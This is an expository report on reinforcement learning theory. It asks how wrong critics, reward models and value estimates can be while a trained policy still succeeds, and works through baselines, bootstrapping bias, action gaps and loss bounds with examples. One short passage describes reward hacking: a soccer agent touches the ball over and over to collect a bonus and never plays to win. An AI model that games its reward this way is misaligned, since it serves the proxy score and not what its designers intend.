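# Can a policy succeed while its learned critic or reward model stays wrong?

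## Policies, critics, reward models and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Engineers have used it to build strong players of backgammon and Go, to control simulated robots, and to train language models on mathematics problems. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. It often also learns to estimate how much future reward to expect, how good an output is, or how the environment will respond. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* starts from an observation many practitioners had made, that an agent often performs very near the optimum while its estimates of future reward are still far from correct.

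### The parts of a reinforcement learner

At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a move. The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Language models roughly fit this description. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus all the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward is zero until the response ends, when the whole response receives a single score.

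What the agent should maximise is the return, the total reward from a given moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, gives the example of a column of three squares with an exit at either end. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step has value. With $\gamma = 1$, going up from the middle square is worth as much as going down, because the agent can still turn round and reach the bottom exit later, so the values no longer show which way to go.

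Two functions summarise the future. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and $\pi$ chooses from then on. Their difference is the advantage,

$$A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Note the subscript. These are facts about one particular policy, and they change when the policy does: the top square is worth less to an agent that wanders than to one that walks straight down. A critic, or value network, is a learned estimate of $V_\pi$ or $Q_\pi$, so it has a moving target, and a critic that was right last week can be wrong today without having changed at all.

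### One actor-critic update

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $A_t$ is the advantage of the action taken at step $t$. The true advantage is unknown. The Monte Carlo method runs the episode to its end and uses the observed return instead. The resulting update is right on average but very noisy, because the return adds up many chance events. Subtracting a baseline, a number that depends only on the state, reduces the noise and leaves the average update unchanged. Actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy, reduce the noise further by using observed rewards for only one or a few steps and the critic's estimate for the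 rest of the return.

Murphy sets out the simplest modern version, advantage actor-critic or A2C, line by line. Here it is with invented numbers.

1. In state $s$ the policy draws an action $a$.
2. The agent receives a reward, say $r = 1$, and finds itself in a new state $s'$.
3. The algorithm forms a target, $y = r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, where $\hat V$ is the critic. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\hat V(s') = 6$, then $y = 6.4$.
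4. It subtracts the critic's estimate for the state just left: $\delta = y - \hat V(s)$. If $\hat V(s) = 4$, then $\delta = 2.4$. This number, the temporal-difference error, serves as a one-sample estimate of the advantage.
5. The critic's estimate for $s$ moves a little towards the target. With a step size of 0.1 it goes from 4 to 4.24.
6. The policy's parameters move by $\eta\,\gamma^t\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $t$ counts the steps since the episode began. Since $\delta$ is positive, action $a$ becomes more probable in $s$.

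Step 3 can go wrong because the critic's target includes its own estimate of the next state's value, a practice known as bootstrapping. Suppose the critic estimates the value of $s'$ as 6, but the true value is 2. The correct target would then be 2.8, $\delta$ would be −1.2, and the action should have become less probable. The error in the estimate for $s'$ therefore reversed the policy's update. It also moved the estimate for $s$ in the wrong direction, which can distort the target for the state before it.

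Repeated updates of this kind converge to the right values under suitable conditions if the policy stays fixed and the critic is a table with one entry per state. With a neural network they can diverge, as Murphy notes, because the procedure treats the target as a constant even though it changes with the parameters. Engineers can control how much each update relies on the critic. They can wait for $n$ real rewards before using the critic's estimate, or blend all the possible waiting times with a parameter $\lambda$ (generalised advantage estimation). Near $\lambda = 0$ the update relies mostly on the critic and has little noise but a lot of bias, while near $\lambda = 1$ it relies mostly on the rewards actually received. So the same wrong critic can do a lot of damage or only a little, depending on these settings.

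### Wrong about the return, wrong about the reward

All of this assumes that a reward is already available. Kazemnejad and colleagues could use a simple rule that checks whether a mathematics answer matches the reference. For many tasks no such rule exists, so designers train a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs or outcomes. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft. No single frame shows whether a player has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool", so the MineCLIP system uses a model, trained on videos paired with text, to score how well the last few frames match a goal described in words. Chat systems commonly get their reward models from people's comparisons of responses. In every case the reward model replaces the intended reward, which would express exactly what the designers want but which they usually cannot write down.

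A critic is wrong when it mispredicts the return that the current policy will collect under the reward it has been given, whereas a reward model is wrong when its scores differ from the intended reward.

A critic can predict returns accurately even when the reward is wrong. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent whose designers add a reward for touching the ball to help it learn. The agent may then learn to touch and release the ball repeatedly without ever trying to win, which is a case of reward hacking. Suppose each touch earns a reward of 1 and the agent touches the ball every second step indefinitely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return at the moment of a touch is $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.26. A critic that outputs this value in that state has no error there.

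More play can correct the critic's errors, because every match produces real returns to compare with its predictions. Those returns include the touching bonus, so they can't show that the bonus itself is wrong. Discovering that takes information from outside the training loop, such as the judgment of a person who watches the game.

Critics and reward models are easy to confuse in practice because they can look almost identical in code. In language-model training, the critic, or value network, is typically a copy of a language model whose output layer gives a single number. Kazemnejad and colleagues mention that developers often start it from the reward model when they have one. But the reward model scores a finished response, while the critic predicts, from an unfinished response, the average score its completions will get, so a perfect critic would also predict the reward model's mistakes.

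A third kind of estimate comes from the dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It is wrong when the actual next state differs from the prediction. This report calls all three kinds of model "estimators".

### Four measures of error

How wrong an estimator is depends on the measure of error, and different measures give conflicting results. For example, suppose a state has three actions, A, B and C, with true $Q$ values of 10, 9 and 2, and the policy picks each a third of the time. The average $Q$ value is 7, so the true advantages are +3, +2 and −5, and a correct update makes A and B more probable and C less probable. The training data came from an earlier policy that took only A and B. Here are four hypothetical critics for this example.

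| Critic | A | B | C | Average error | Order, best first | Agreement with the true update | Error on C (no data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truth* | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shifted | 20 | 19 | 12 | 10 | A, B, C | 1.00 | 10 |
| Swapped | 9 | 10 | 2 | 0.67 | B, A, C | 0.97 | 0 |
| Low on B | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | A, B, C | 0.68 | 0 |
| Blind to C | 10 | 9 | 12 | 3.33 | C, A, B | −0.90 | 10 |

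Numerical error is the gap between the estimate and the true value, averaged here over the three actions. The shifted critic has by far the largest numerical error of the four, but the error is harmless because it is the same 10 for every action and so doesn't change the advantages.

Ranking error means putting actions in the wrong order, and it is the error that matters for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The swapped critic has the smallest numerical error in the table, but an agent using it would still choose B.

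For an actor-critic method, the relevant measure is the direction of the policy update. The agreement column gives the cosine of the angle between each critic's update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For the usual softmax policy, with all actions equally likely, the update changes each action's score in proportion to its advantage. The critic that is low on B ranks the actions correctly but turns B's advantage from +2 into −2, so the policy learns to avoid an action that is better than average. The swapped critic ranks the wrong action first but gives a nearly perfect update, because the correct update here mostly moves probability away from C. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that real critics are biased and are not trained to convergence, so the actor's step may differ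 substantially from the true policy gradient.

A critic can also be wrong outside its training data. The critic with no data on C matches the truth exactly on the recorded data, so a test on that data would find no error. Yet it rates C, the worst action, as the best and nearly reverses the update. New data would soon correct this if the policy kept picking C a third of the time during training. The danger is greatest when the data is fixed, or when the deployed system meets situations that were absent from training. Coverage is how much of the relevant space the data has tested. The effect of the error also depends on the policy, since the same error would hardly affect the update for a policy that almost never took C.

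I chose those numbers to make the measures disagree, but they also disagree in trained systems.

In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) trained a critic with one adjustable weight on a two-state problem in which the best policy always heads for the second state. The critic's initial estimates were −20 and −10, while the true values were 0.64 and 1.44. The estimates were far off, but they correctly ranked the second state higher, so the policy was optimal. Temporal-difference learning then moved the estimates to 1.76 and 0.88. These were much closer to the true values but ranked the first state higher, so the policy was no longer optimal.

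The example is a little unfair because a critic with one weight could not have fitted both values. But Weaver and Baxter found the same thing in backgammon with a network that had 209 inputs and no hidden layer, which is still tiny by present standards. In one run, the share of games won against a fixed opponent fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and the error in the estimated values halved during the later part of that fall.

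Size alone does not remove the problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues examined the critic of a seven-billion-parameter language model being trained on competition mathematics. Their critics scored well on explained variance, a standard measure of how well a critic accounts for the differences between returns, with values of 0.7 to 0.9 across tasks. The researchers then sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution, estimated the true value of each from 256 completions, and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, the critic picked the best step at close to the rate of chance. The test is harsh, because most reasoning steps barely change the odds of success and the five candidates must often be nearly tied. Still, estimates averaged from a few fresh completions of each step consistently passed it. The critic's errors also grew towards the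 end of a solution, and the researchers hypothesise that this is because later steps are more varied and less like the training data.

### When the estimator is in use

Acting requires only the first of the six steps in the actor-critic update. The critic is used in steps 3 to 5 and shapes the policy through $\delta$. This holds for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the actor-critic algorithm that Kazemnejad and colleagues studied. Developers normally drop PPO's critic once training ends, so its errors can then affect behaviour only through the changes they have already made to the policy.

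Other designs use a critic or other estimator whenever they act, not just during training, which is decision-time use. An agent trained by Q-learning has no separate policy. It takes the action with the highest estimated $Q$, so if the estimates rank the wrong action highest, the agent takes it. The Go program AlphaGo had both a policy and a value network, and its search used the value network during play.

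A dynamics model can also be used either to choose actions or only to train the policy. In what Murphy calls decision-time planning, the system uses the model to search through possible futures, takes the first action of the best one, observes the result and searches again. In background planning, the model generates imagined experience for training the policy, which can then act without the model. A reward model may likewise be used only in training, or it may also be used in deployment, for example to score sixteen responses so that the system can send the user the highest-scoring one.

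Some errors do more harm when the estimator is used at decision time. A search for the highest estimate tends to find options whose estimates are too high. A system that used the critic that doesn't account for C to choose actions would make this mistake at its first choice. An estimator used only in training can't cause this kind of error in the deployed system, but because the system doesn't consult it, what it has learned is also weaker evidence of what the system will do.

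The made-up table shows that a policy can succeed while the estimator beside it is inaccurate. It doesn't show how often this happens in systems that work, or how large the errors are. A separate question is whether the estimator's content shows what the system will pursue. An engineer who inspects a trained system and finds a reward model close to the intended reward, or a critic that assigns high values to the right outcomes, may want to conclude that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers intend in new situations as well as in training. Whether this follows depends on how the estimator is connected to the policy that acts.

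## Why a policy can improve under a wrong critic

In the table of invented critics, the one that overestimated every action by 10 gave exactly the right policy update. A short proof shows that a critic's error, however large, doesn't change the average update if the error is the same for every action in a state and the agent uses actual returns for the rest of the calculation.

### The policy gradient with a baseline

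Suppose first that the agent makes a single decision and stops. Its expected return is $J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,Q(a)$. The values $Q(a)$ don't depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_a Q(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$.

With many steps this looks harder, because changing $\theta$ also changes the agent's later choices and the states it reaches. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, deal with this by writing the gradient of one state's value in terms of the gradient of the next state's:

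$$\nabla V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \Big[ \nabla \pi(a|s)\, Q_\pi(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\,\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \nabla V_\pi(s') \Big]$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The first term is the effect of changing the present choice and the second is the effect of changing all the later ones. Substituting the equation into itself again and again turns the second term into more copies of the first, one for each state the agent might reach. What remains is

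$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s)\, Q_\pi(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, with later visits discounted. There is no term for how $d$ itself changes with $\theta$, so the agent can estimate the gradient from the states it happens to visit. And since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the inner sum is an average of $Q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)$ over the policy's own actions.

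Now subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from $Q_\pi(s,a)$. This changes the inner sum by

$$-\sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s)\, b(s) = -\,b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = -\,b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so shifting every action's estimated return by the same amount $b(s)$ doesn't change the expected policy gradient. This is true for any $b(s)$, even the output of an untrained network.

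The argument requires $b$ to be the same for every action, since otherwise we could not factor it out of the sum. Several research groups tried baselines that also depend on the action, with a correction term to remove the bias, and reported large reductions in noise. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that the learned versions did not reduce the noise below that of a state-only baseline on the usual benchmarks. They traced the reported gains to details of the code that differed from the published methods.

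### Two actions and one logit

A two-action example shows how a bad baseline can still hurt learning. An agent chooses between a good action with reward 1 and a bad action with reward 0. One parameter, the logit $\theta$, sets the probability of the good action to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the two actions are equally likely, and $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. Each sample of the gradient is $(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi$, where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline.

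| Baseline | Sample after the good action | Sample after the bad action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 49.75 |
| −99 | 50 | −49.5 | 0.25 | 49.75 |

When the baseline is the true value, every sample equals the gradient exactly. A baseline of 100 leaves the samples correct on average but makes them so noisy that a single one carries almost no information about which action is better. The agent then needs about 40,000 samples to bring the noise in their average down to the size of the gradient.

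Even in this problem, a more accurate critic does not always give less noise. The variance of a sample is $p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2$, which is smallest when the baseline $b$ is $1-p$, while the true value of the state is $p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.5$. Once the agent takes the good action 90% of the time, the value is 0.9 and the least noisy baseline is 0.1, so a critic stuck at zero would give less noise than a perfect one.

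### A correct average does not guarantee learning

The proof covers only the average of a single update. Over a long sequence of updates, the policy's actions determine the data it learns from, and a wrong baseline can do more than slow learning.

The last two rows of the table have the same noise, but a baseline of 100 makes either action less likely after the agent takes it, whereas a baseline of −99 makes it more likely. With a step size of 0.1 and a baseline of −99, if the agent draws the bad action first, the probability of the good action falls from 0.5 to about 0.007. The next draw is almost certainly the bad action again, which lowers that probability further. Under the baseline of 100, drawing the good action first also lowers its probability to about 0.007, but every bad action after that raises it.

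Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first pattern committal behaviour. They studied it mainly in natural policy gradient, a variant that here divides each update by the probability of the action taken. On the same two-action problem with a baseline of −1, they ran 100 agents for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. Between 5% and 22% of the agents settled on the bad action, with more failures at larger step sizes. They also proved that with any fixed negative baseline, the agent has a nonzero chance of picking the bad action forever. Ordinary policy gradient eventually escapes the bad action in this problem, but it can take a very long time.

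Reducing the noise doesn't always help. In a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the least variance can lead to the wrong action, because it can fall below 0.7 and reinforce the second-best action. A noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best action with certainty. They saw a similar pattern in a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms, where they computed every $Q$ value exactly, so only the baseline was wrong. Agents whose baseline was 1 too low got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

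The true value does have a special advantage as a baseline. Earlier work had shown that natural policy gradient without a baseline can settle on a worse action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proved that the same method reaches the best policy with probability 1 when it uses the true state value as its baseline and suitable step sizes. The variance is unbounded in both cases, so variance can't explain the difference. The paper's explanation is that the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, so the agent keeps trying every action.

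That suggests another remedy, which is to guarantee exploration directly. Chung and colleagues also proved that any bounded baseline works, even one from a bad critic, if a separate rule picks the actions and gives each one a large enough probability, and the update corrects for the difference between that rule and the policy. All of these proofs are for small, idealised problems, and only experiments can show how often large networks get stuck in this way.

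### Errors in the value of the next state

So far the critic has only supplied the number to subtract. An actor-critic method usually also uses it to stand in for the part of the return that the agent hasn't yet observed, and here the protection ends. Write the critic as the true value plus an error, $\hat V = V_\pi + e$. Averaging the temporal-difference error $\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$ over what can happen after action $a$ gives

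$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s,a] = A_\pi(s,a) - e(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[e(s') \mid s,a].$$

The critic's error in the current state, $e(s)$, acts as a baseline, so it doesn't bias the average update. The error in the next state depends on where the action leads, so it biases the update if it differs between the states that the actions lead to. An error that is the same everywhere shifts the estimates for all actions equally and cancels out.

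To put numbers on this, let the good action lead to state $X$ and the bad action to state $Y$, both with a true value of 0, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The expected gradient is then

$$0.25 \times \big(1 + 0.9\,(e_X - e_Y)\big).$$

If the critic's values are 100 too high in both states, the gradient is still 0.25. If its value for $X$ is correct but its value for $Y$ is 2 too high, the gradient is −0.2 and the agent learns to prefer the bad action. An error of about 1.1 in the value for $Y$ alone would make the gradient zero.

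A constant error can also mislead the policy when one action ends the episode and another continues it. There is no next state after the episode ends, so the algorithm uses a value of zero instead of the critic's estimate. A critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere therefore biases the policy towards continuing. This applies to a language model choosing whether to stop writing.

More data can't fix the bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider it more pernicious than noise for this reason, since even with unlimited samples the algorithm may fail to converge or may settle on a policy that isn't even a local optimum. What engineers can do is rely less on the critic. In generalised advantage estimation, with its blending parameter $\lambda$, the errors in future states enter the average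 as

$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{m \ge 1} \gamma^m \lambda^{m-1}\, \mathbb{E}[e(s_{t+m}) \mid s,a].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is zero, and any critic gives an unbiased update. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the error in the next state has a weight of 0.045 instead of 0.9. The critic that overestimated $Y$ by 2 and was right about every later state would now give a gradient of 0.2275, which is 9% too small but has the right sign. In practice the critic would probably also be wrong about the states after $Y$, and those errors have their own weights.

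Schulman and colleagues also interpret this in terms of reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode, all the added terms cancel except the first $-\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same whatever $\Phi$ is. The temporal-difference error $\delta$ is the shaped reward with the critic as $\Phi$. A wrong critic is therefore a harmless change to the reward as long as the agent adds up the whole return, and the bias comes from cutting the sum short before the errors have cancelled.

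When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate critic usually leaves some bias. Garg's (2024) university course slides, *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, list "higher bias if value is wrong (it always is)" as the drawback of relying on the critic.

### Critics that are wrong where it doesn't matter

The two kinds of harmless error so far, in the level of a state and in the level of all states, are special cases of something broader. Suppose a critic $f(s,a)$ replaces $Q_\pi(s,a)$ in the policy gradient. The resulting error in the gradient is

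$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\pi(s,a) - f(s,a))\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\big],$$

with states and actions drawn as the policy visits them. The update is exact whenever this is zero, that is, when the critic's error is uncorrelated with every direction in which the policy's parameters can move its probabilities. The error itself can be large.

Sutton and colleagues found two conditions that together guarantee that the critic's error is uncorrelated with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. First, training has brought the critic to a minimum of its mean squared error under the current policy. The error is then uncorrelated with $\nabla_w f$, where $w$ is the critic's parameters, because otherwise adjusting $w$ would reduce the mean squared error. Second, the critic has a form in which $\nabla_w f = \nabla_\theta \log \pi$, so the error is also uncorrelated with $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$. A critic of this form is called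 compatible with the policy.

An example shows how little such a critic has to get right. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and, in each, chooses between two actions with equal probability. Action 1 is better than action 2 by 3 in the first state and worse by 1 in the second. The policy has a single logit that sets the probability of action 1 in both states. On average, action 1 is better by $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$. The true gradient is 0.25 times this average, or 0.25.

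The compatible critic has one parameter, and its best fit scores action 1 higher by 1 in both states. That difference is off by 2 in each state, and in the second state the critic scores the wrong action higher. Yet it gives exactly the right update, 0.25, because the policy has one logit shared by both states and can't treat them differently. An agent that always took the action the critic scored higher would choose wrongly every time it reached the second state.

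Konda and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, independently reached the same result in geometric terms. $Q_\pi$ can be written as a list of numbers, one for each state and action. Each component of the policy gradient is a weighted sum over this list, so the gradient depends only on the projection of $Q_\pi$ onto the space spanned by those weightings. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, the list has 5,000 entries. If the policy has 10 parameters, at most 10 combinations of those entries affect the update, so the critic can be wrong in at least 4,990 dimensions without changing it. Konda and Tsitsiklis concluded that the critic doesn't need to try to learn the exact value function.

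The result has limits. The projection depends on the current policy, so the critic has to keep up as the policy changes, and Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof requires the actor to learn much more slowly than the critic. They guarantee only that the gradient approaches zero, which usually means a local optimum. For a critic that bootstraps, they could prove only that the gradient becomes small. Compatibility is also very restrictive. In a footnote, Sutton and colleagues credit Tsitsiklis with the remark that critics linear in their parameters may be the only ones that satisfy it, and Wen and colleagues point out that the neural networks in use today don't.

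For policies that output a single continuous action, such as the torques in a robot's joints, the update instead needs the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. A critic that is 100 too high everywhere but has the right slope gives the correct update. If the critic's error is $0.01 \sin(1000a)$, its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, note that the usual compatible critic scales badly to deep policies because its form depends on the actor's internal structure. They trained a separate network to estimate the slope directly, and it gave the best results at the time on a simulated octopus arm.

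A policy can also improve without an exact gradient. A small enough step raises the expected return whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient, so a critic can improve the policy even if it meets none of the conditions for an exact gradient. This is probably more relevant to large networks than the exact case. The guarantee is much weaker, though, because nothing ensures that a given critic's updates stay within 90 degrees, and the final policy can be worse than the one exact updates would have reached.

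### Greedy policies and the action gap

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so its choice depends only on which action ranks first. Adding the same constant to all the estimates in a state doesn't change that choice.

Other errors are harmless if they are small enough. Farahmand defines the action gap of a state with two actions as the difference between their optimal values, $g(s) = |Q^*(s,1) - Q^*(s,2)|$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking an action and then acting optimally. If both estimates are off by less than $g(s)/2$, the better action's estimate stays above the midpoint between the true values and the worse action's stays below it. The agent therefore picks the better action, and more accurate estimates would not change its choice. With more than two actions, the same argument applies to the gap between the best and second-best actions.

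Errors larger than half the gap between two actions' values can make the policy choose the worse action, but when the gap is small, that choice reduces the return only slightly. Farahmand combines the two effects in a theorem for problems with two actions. Suppose the share of states with a gap between 0 and $t$ is at most proportional to $t^\zeta$, where a larger $\zeta$ means fewer near-ties. Then the average loss in return is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1+\zeta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the estimates. With $\zeta = 1$, halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter.

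Farahmand illustrates this with value iteration, which improves all its estimates in repeated sweeps, on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$. The policy was nearly optimal long before the values were accurate. After $k$ sweeps, the error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to $\gamma^k$, and the policy's loss in proportion to $\gamma^{1.85k}$. At those rates, fifty sweeps reduce the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

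### How much a small error can cost

The action gap helps only if the gaps are large compared with the errors. For the worst case there is a standard bound, which Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened from an earlier result by Bertsekas. Suppose $\hat V$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value function $V^*$ in every state, and the agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities and always takes the action that looks best according to $\hat V$. Then its return from any state falls short of the optimum by at most

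$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof starts from the state with the greatest loss, $L$, where the agent preferred its action to the optimal one. The estimate can make the optimal action look worse by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ and the chosen action look better by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the mistake itself adds at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ to the loss. The loss from the next step on is at most $L$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma L$. Hence $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives the bound $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

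For an error of 0.1 and a discount of 0.99, the bound is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 19.8$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so an error of a thousandth of that range could lower the return by about a fifth of the range. When the agent ranks actions by an estimate of $Q^*$ instead, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 20.

An agent's loss can come very close to the bound, although the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) call the bound quite likely loose, which seems right for typical problems. Suppose an agent in a room receives a reward of −0.19 for each step it stays and 0 for leaving, with no further rewards outside. The best policy is to leave at once, so the optimal value is 0 both inside and outside. If the estimated values are +0.1 inside and −0.1 outside, and the discount factor is 0.99, the agent values staying at $-0.19 +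 0.99 \times 0.1 = -0.091$ and leaving at $-0.099$. It therefore stays, and because the comparison is the same at every step, it stays forever and loses 19. The estimate for each action is off by 0.099, just over half the action gap of 0.19.

The mistake lowers the return so much because the agent repeats it about a hundred times before discounting makes further repeats negligible. Because its estimate is frozen, the agent can't correct it. If it kept learning from its returns, it would soon find that the room is worth −19 under its current policy and would leave.

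Engineers can't compute the bound without knowing $V^*$. They can instead measure the largest change in any estimate during one sweep of value iteration, divide it by $1-\gamma$, and use the result in place of $\varepsilon$. This loosens the bound by adding a second factor of $1-\gamma$ to the denominator. If the largest change is 0.1 and the discount is 0.99, the bound becomes 1,980, which is useless when returns can't exceed 100.

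Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can lose little return and still be far from success. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps away, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much.

### What the update leaves out

Policy updates use very little of what an accurate critic predicts. Sutton and colleagues observe that their condition requires the critic to get the relative values of the actions in each state right, but not their absolute level or how values vary between states. A policy with few parameters needs only certain averages of those relative values. With bootstrapping, updates again depend on how values vary between states, but only between the states that different actions lead to.

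Many different critics therefore produce the same update, so you can't tell from a policy's improvement which of them trained it. Quasi-Newton optimization has a similar result, a theorem about estimates of a function's curvature. Nor does a critic's low average error show that it will improve the policy, because a critic can predict returns well across states and still misjudge the small differences between actions. The language-model critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined mostly did this.

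The level of the critic's value in a state cancels out of the policy update, but someone using the critic as a forecast needs that level to tell whether a robot is about to fall or a half-written proof is likely to succeed. Only the critic's own training corrects errors in that level, and only in the states that the data covers.

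## How accurate critics are in agents that succeed

In theory, a critic can be badly wrong while its policy keeps improving. Researchers measure how wrong critics are in practice by running the current policy of an agent that is learning well from many states and comparing the returns with the critic's predictions.

### Simulated robots

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* for agents that learned to make simulated robots hop and walk. They trained the agents with PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which both try to limit how far each update moves the policy. Each update used about 2,000 steps of experience.

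Each critic was trained to predict its own previous estimate plus the estimated advantage. On states held out from training, the critics predicted this target well, but their estimates were off by about 50% when compared with the returns that the agents went on to collect. Even a perfect critic would show some error here, because returns vary by chance. But the error against returns was fairly small on the states used for training, which suggests that the critics had trouble generalising to new states.

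The gradient estimates used to update the policy were also poor. Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and measured how well the usual 2,000-sample estimates agreed with it. The agents kept improving even though the agreement was weak, and sometimes zero or negative. Agreement fell as training went on and was lowest for the humanoid, the most complex robot.

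The researchers measured how much the critic helped by comparing three baselines under a fixed policy: the critic, a constant zero, and a close approximation to the true values, fitted to five million state-action pairs. The approximation made the gradient estimates much more consistent with each other. With 2,000 samples, the critic did only slightly better than the constant zero. Still, agents trained without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward.

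Ilyas and colleagues could not explain why such a small difference in the gradients mattered so much, and asked whether the critic does more than reduce noise. One possible explanation is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues studied. If most rewards are positive and the baseline is zero, nearly every action the agent tries, good or bad, becomes more likely. Even a critic that is off by half would prevent much of that.

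### Why a low training error proves little

The robots' critics did well on their own training loss and badly against real returns. Part of the reason is that the training target contained the critic's own estimates. The cleanest analysis of this problem concerns the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q_\pi(s',a')\big]$$

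The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when we fill in a critic's estimates. Engineers like it because they can compute it from recorded data without knowing any true values. If it is zero for every state and action the policy can reach, the critic is exactly right.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that a small Bellman error guarantees much less. Let $\Delta$ be the critic's error relative to the true value. Then the Bellman error is

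$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big],$$

so errors in the same direction in successive states largely cancel. Take $\gamma = 0.99$. A critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. A critic that is off by only 1, but too high or too low at random, also has a Bellman error of about 1. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from 0.5 to 100.

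When data is missing, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly and still be far from the true values. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contains only a single step from state $s_0$ to state $s_1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that assigns 99 to $s_0$ and 100 to $s_1$ satisfies the equation exactly, since $99 = 0 + 0.99 \times 100$. Any other pair of values in the same ratio also satisfies it.

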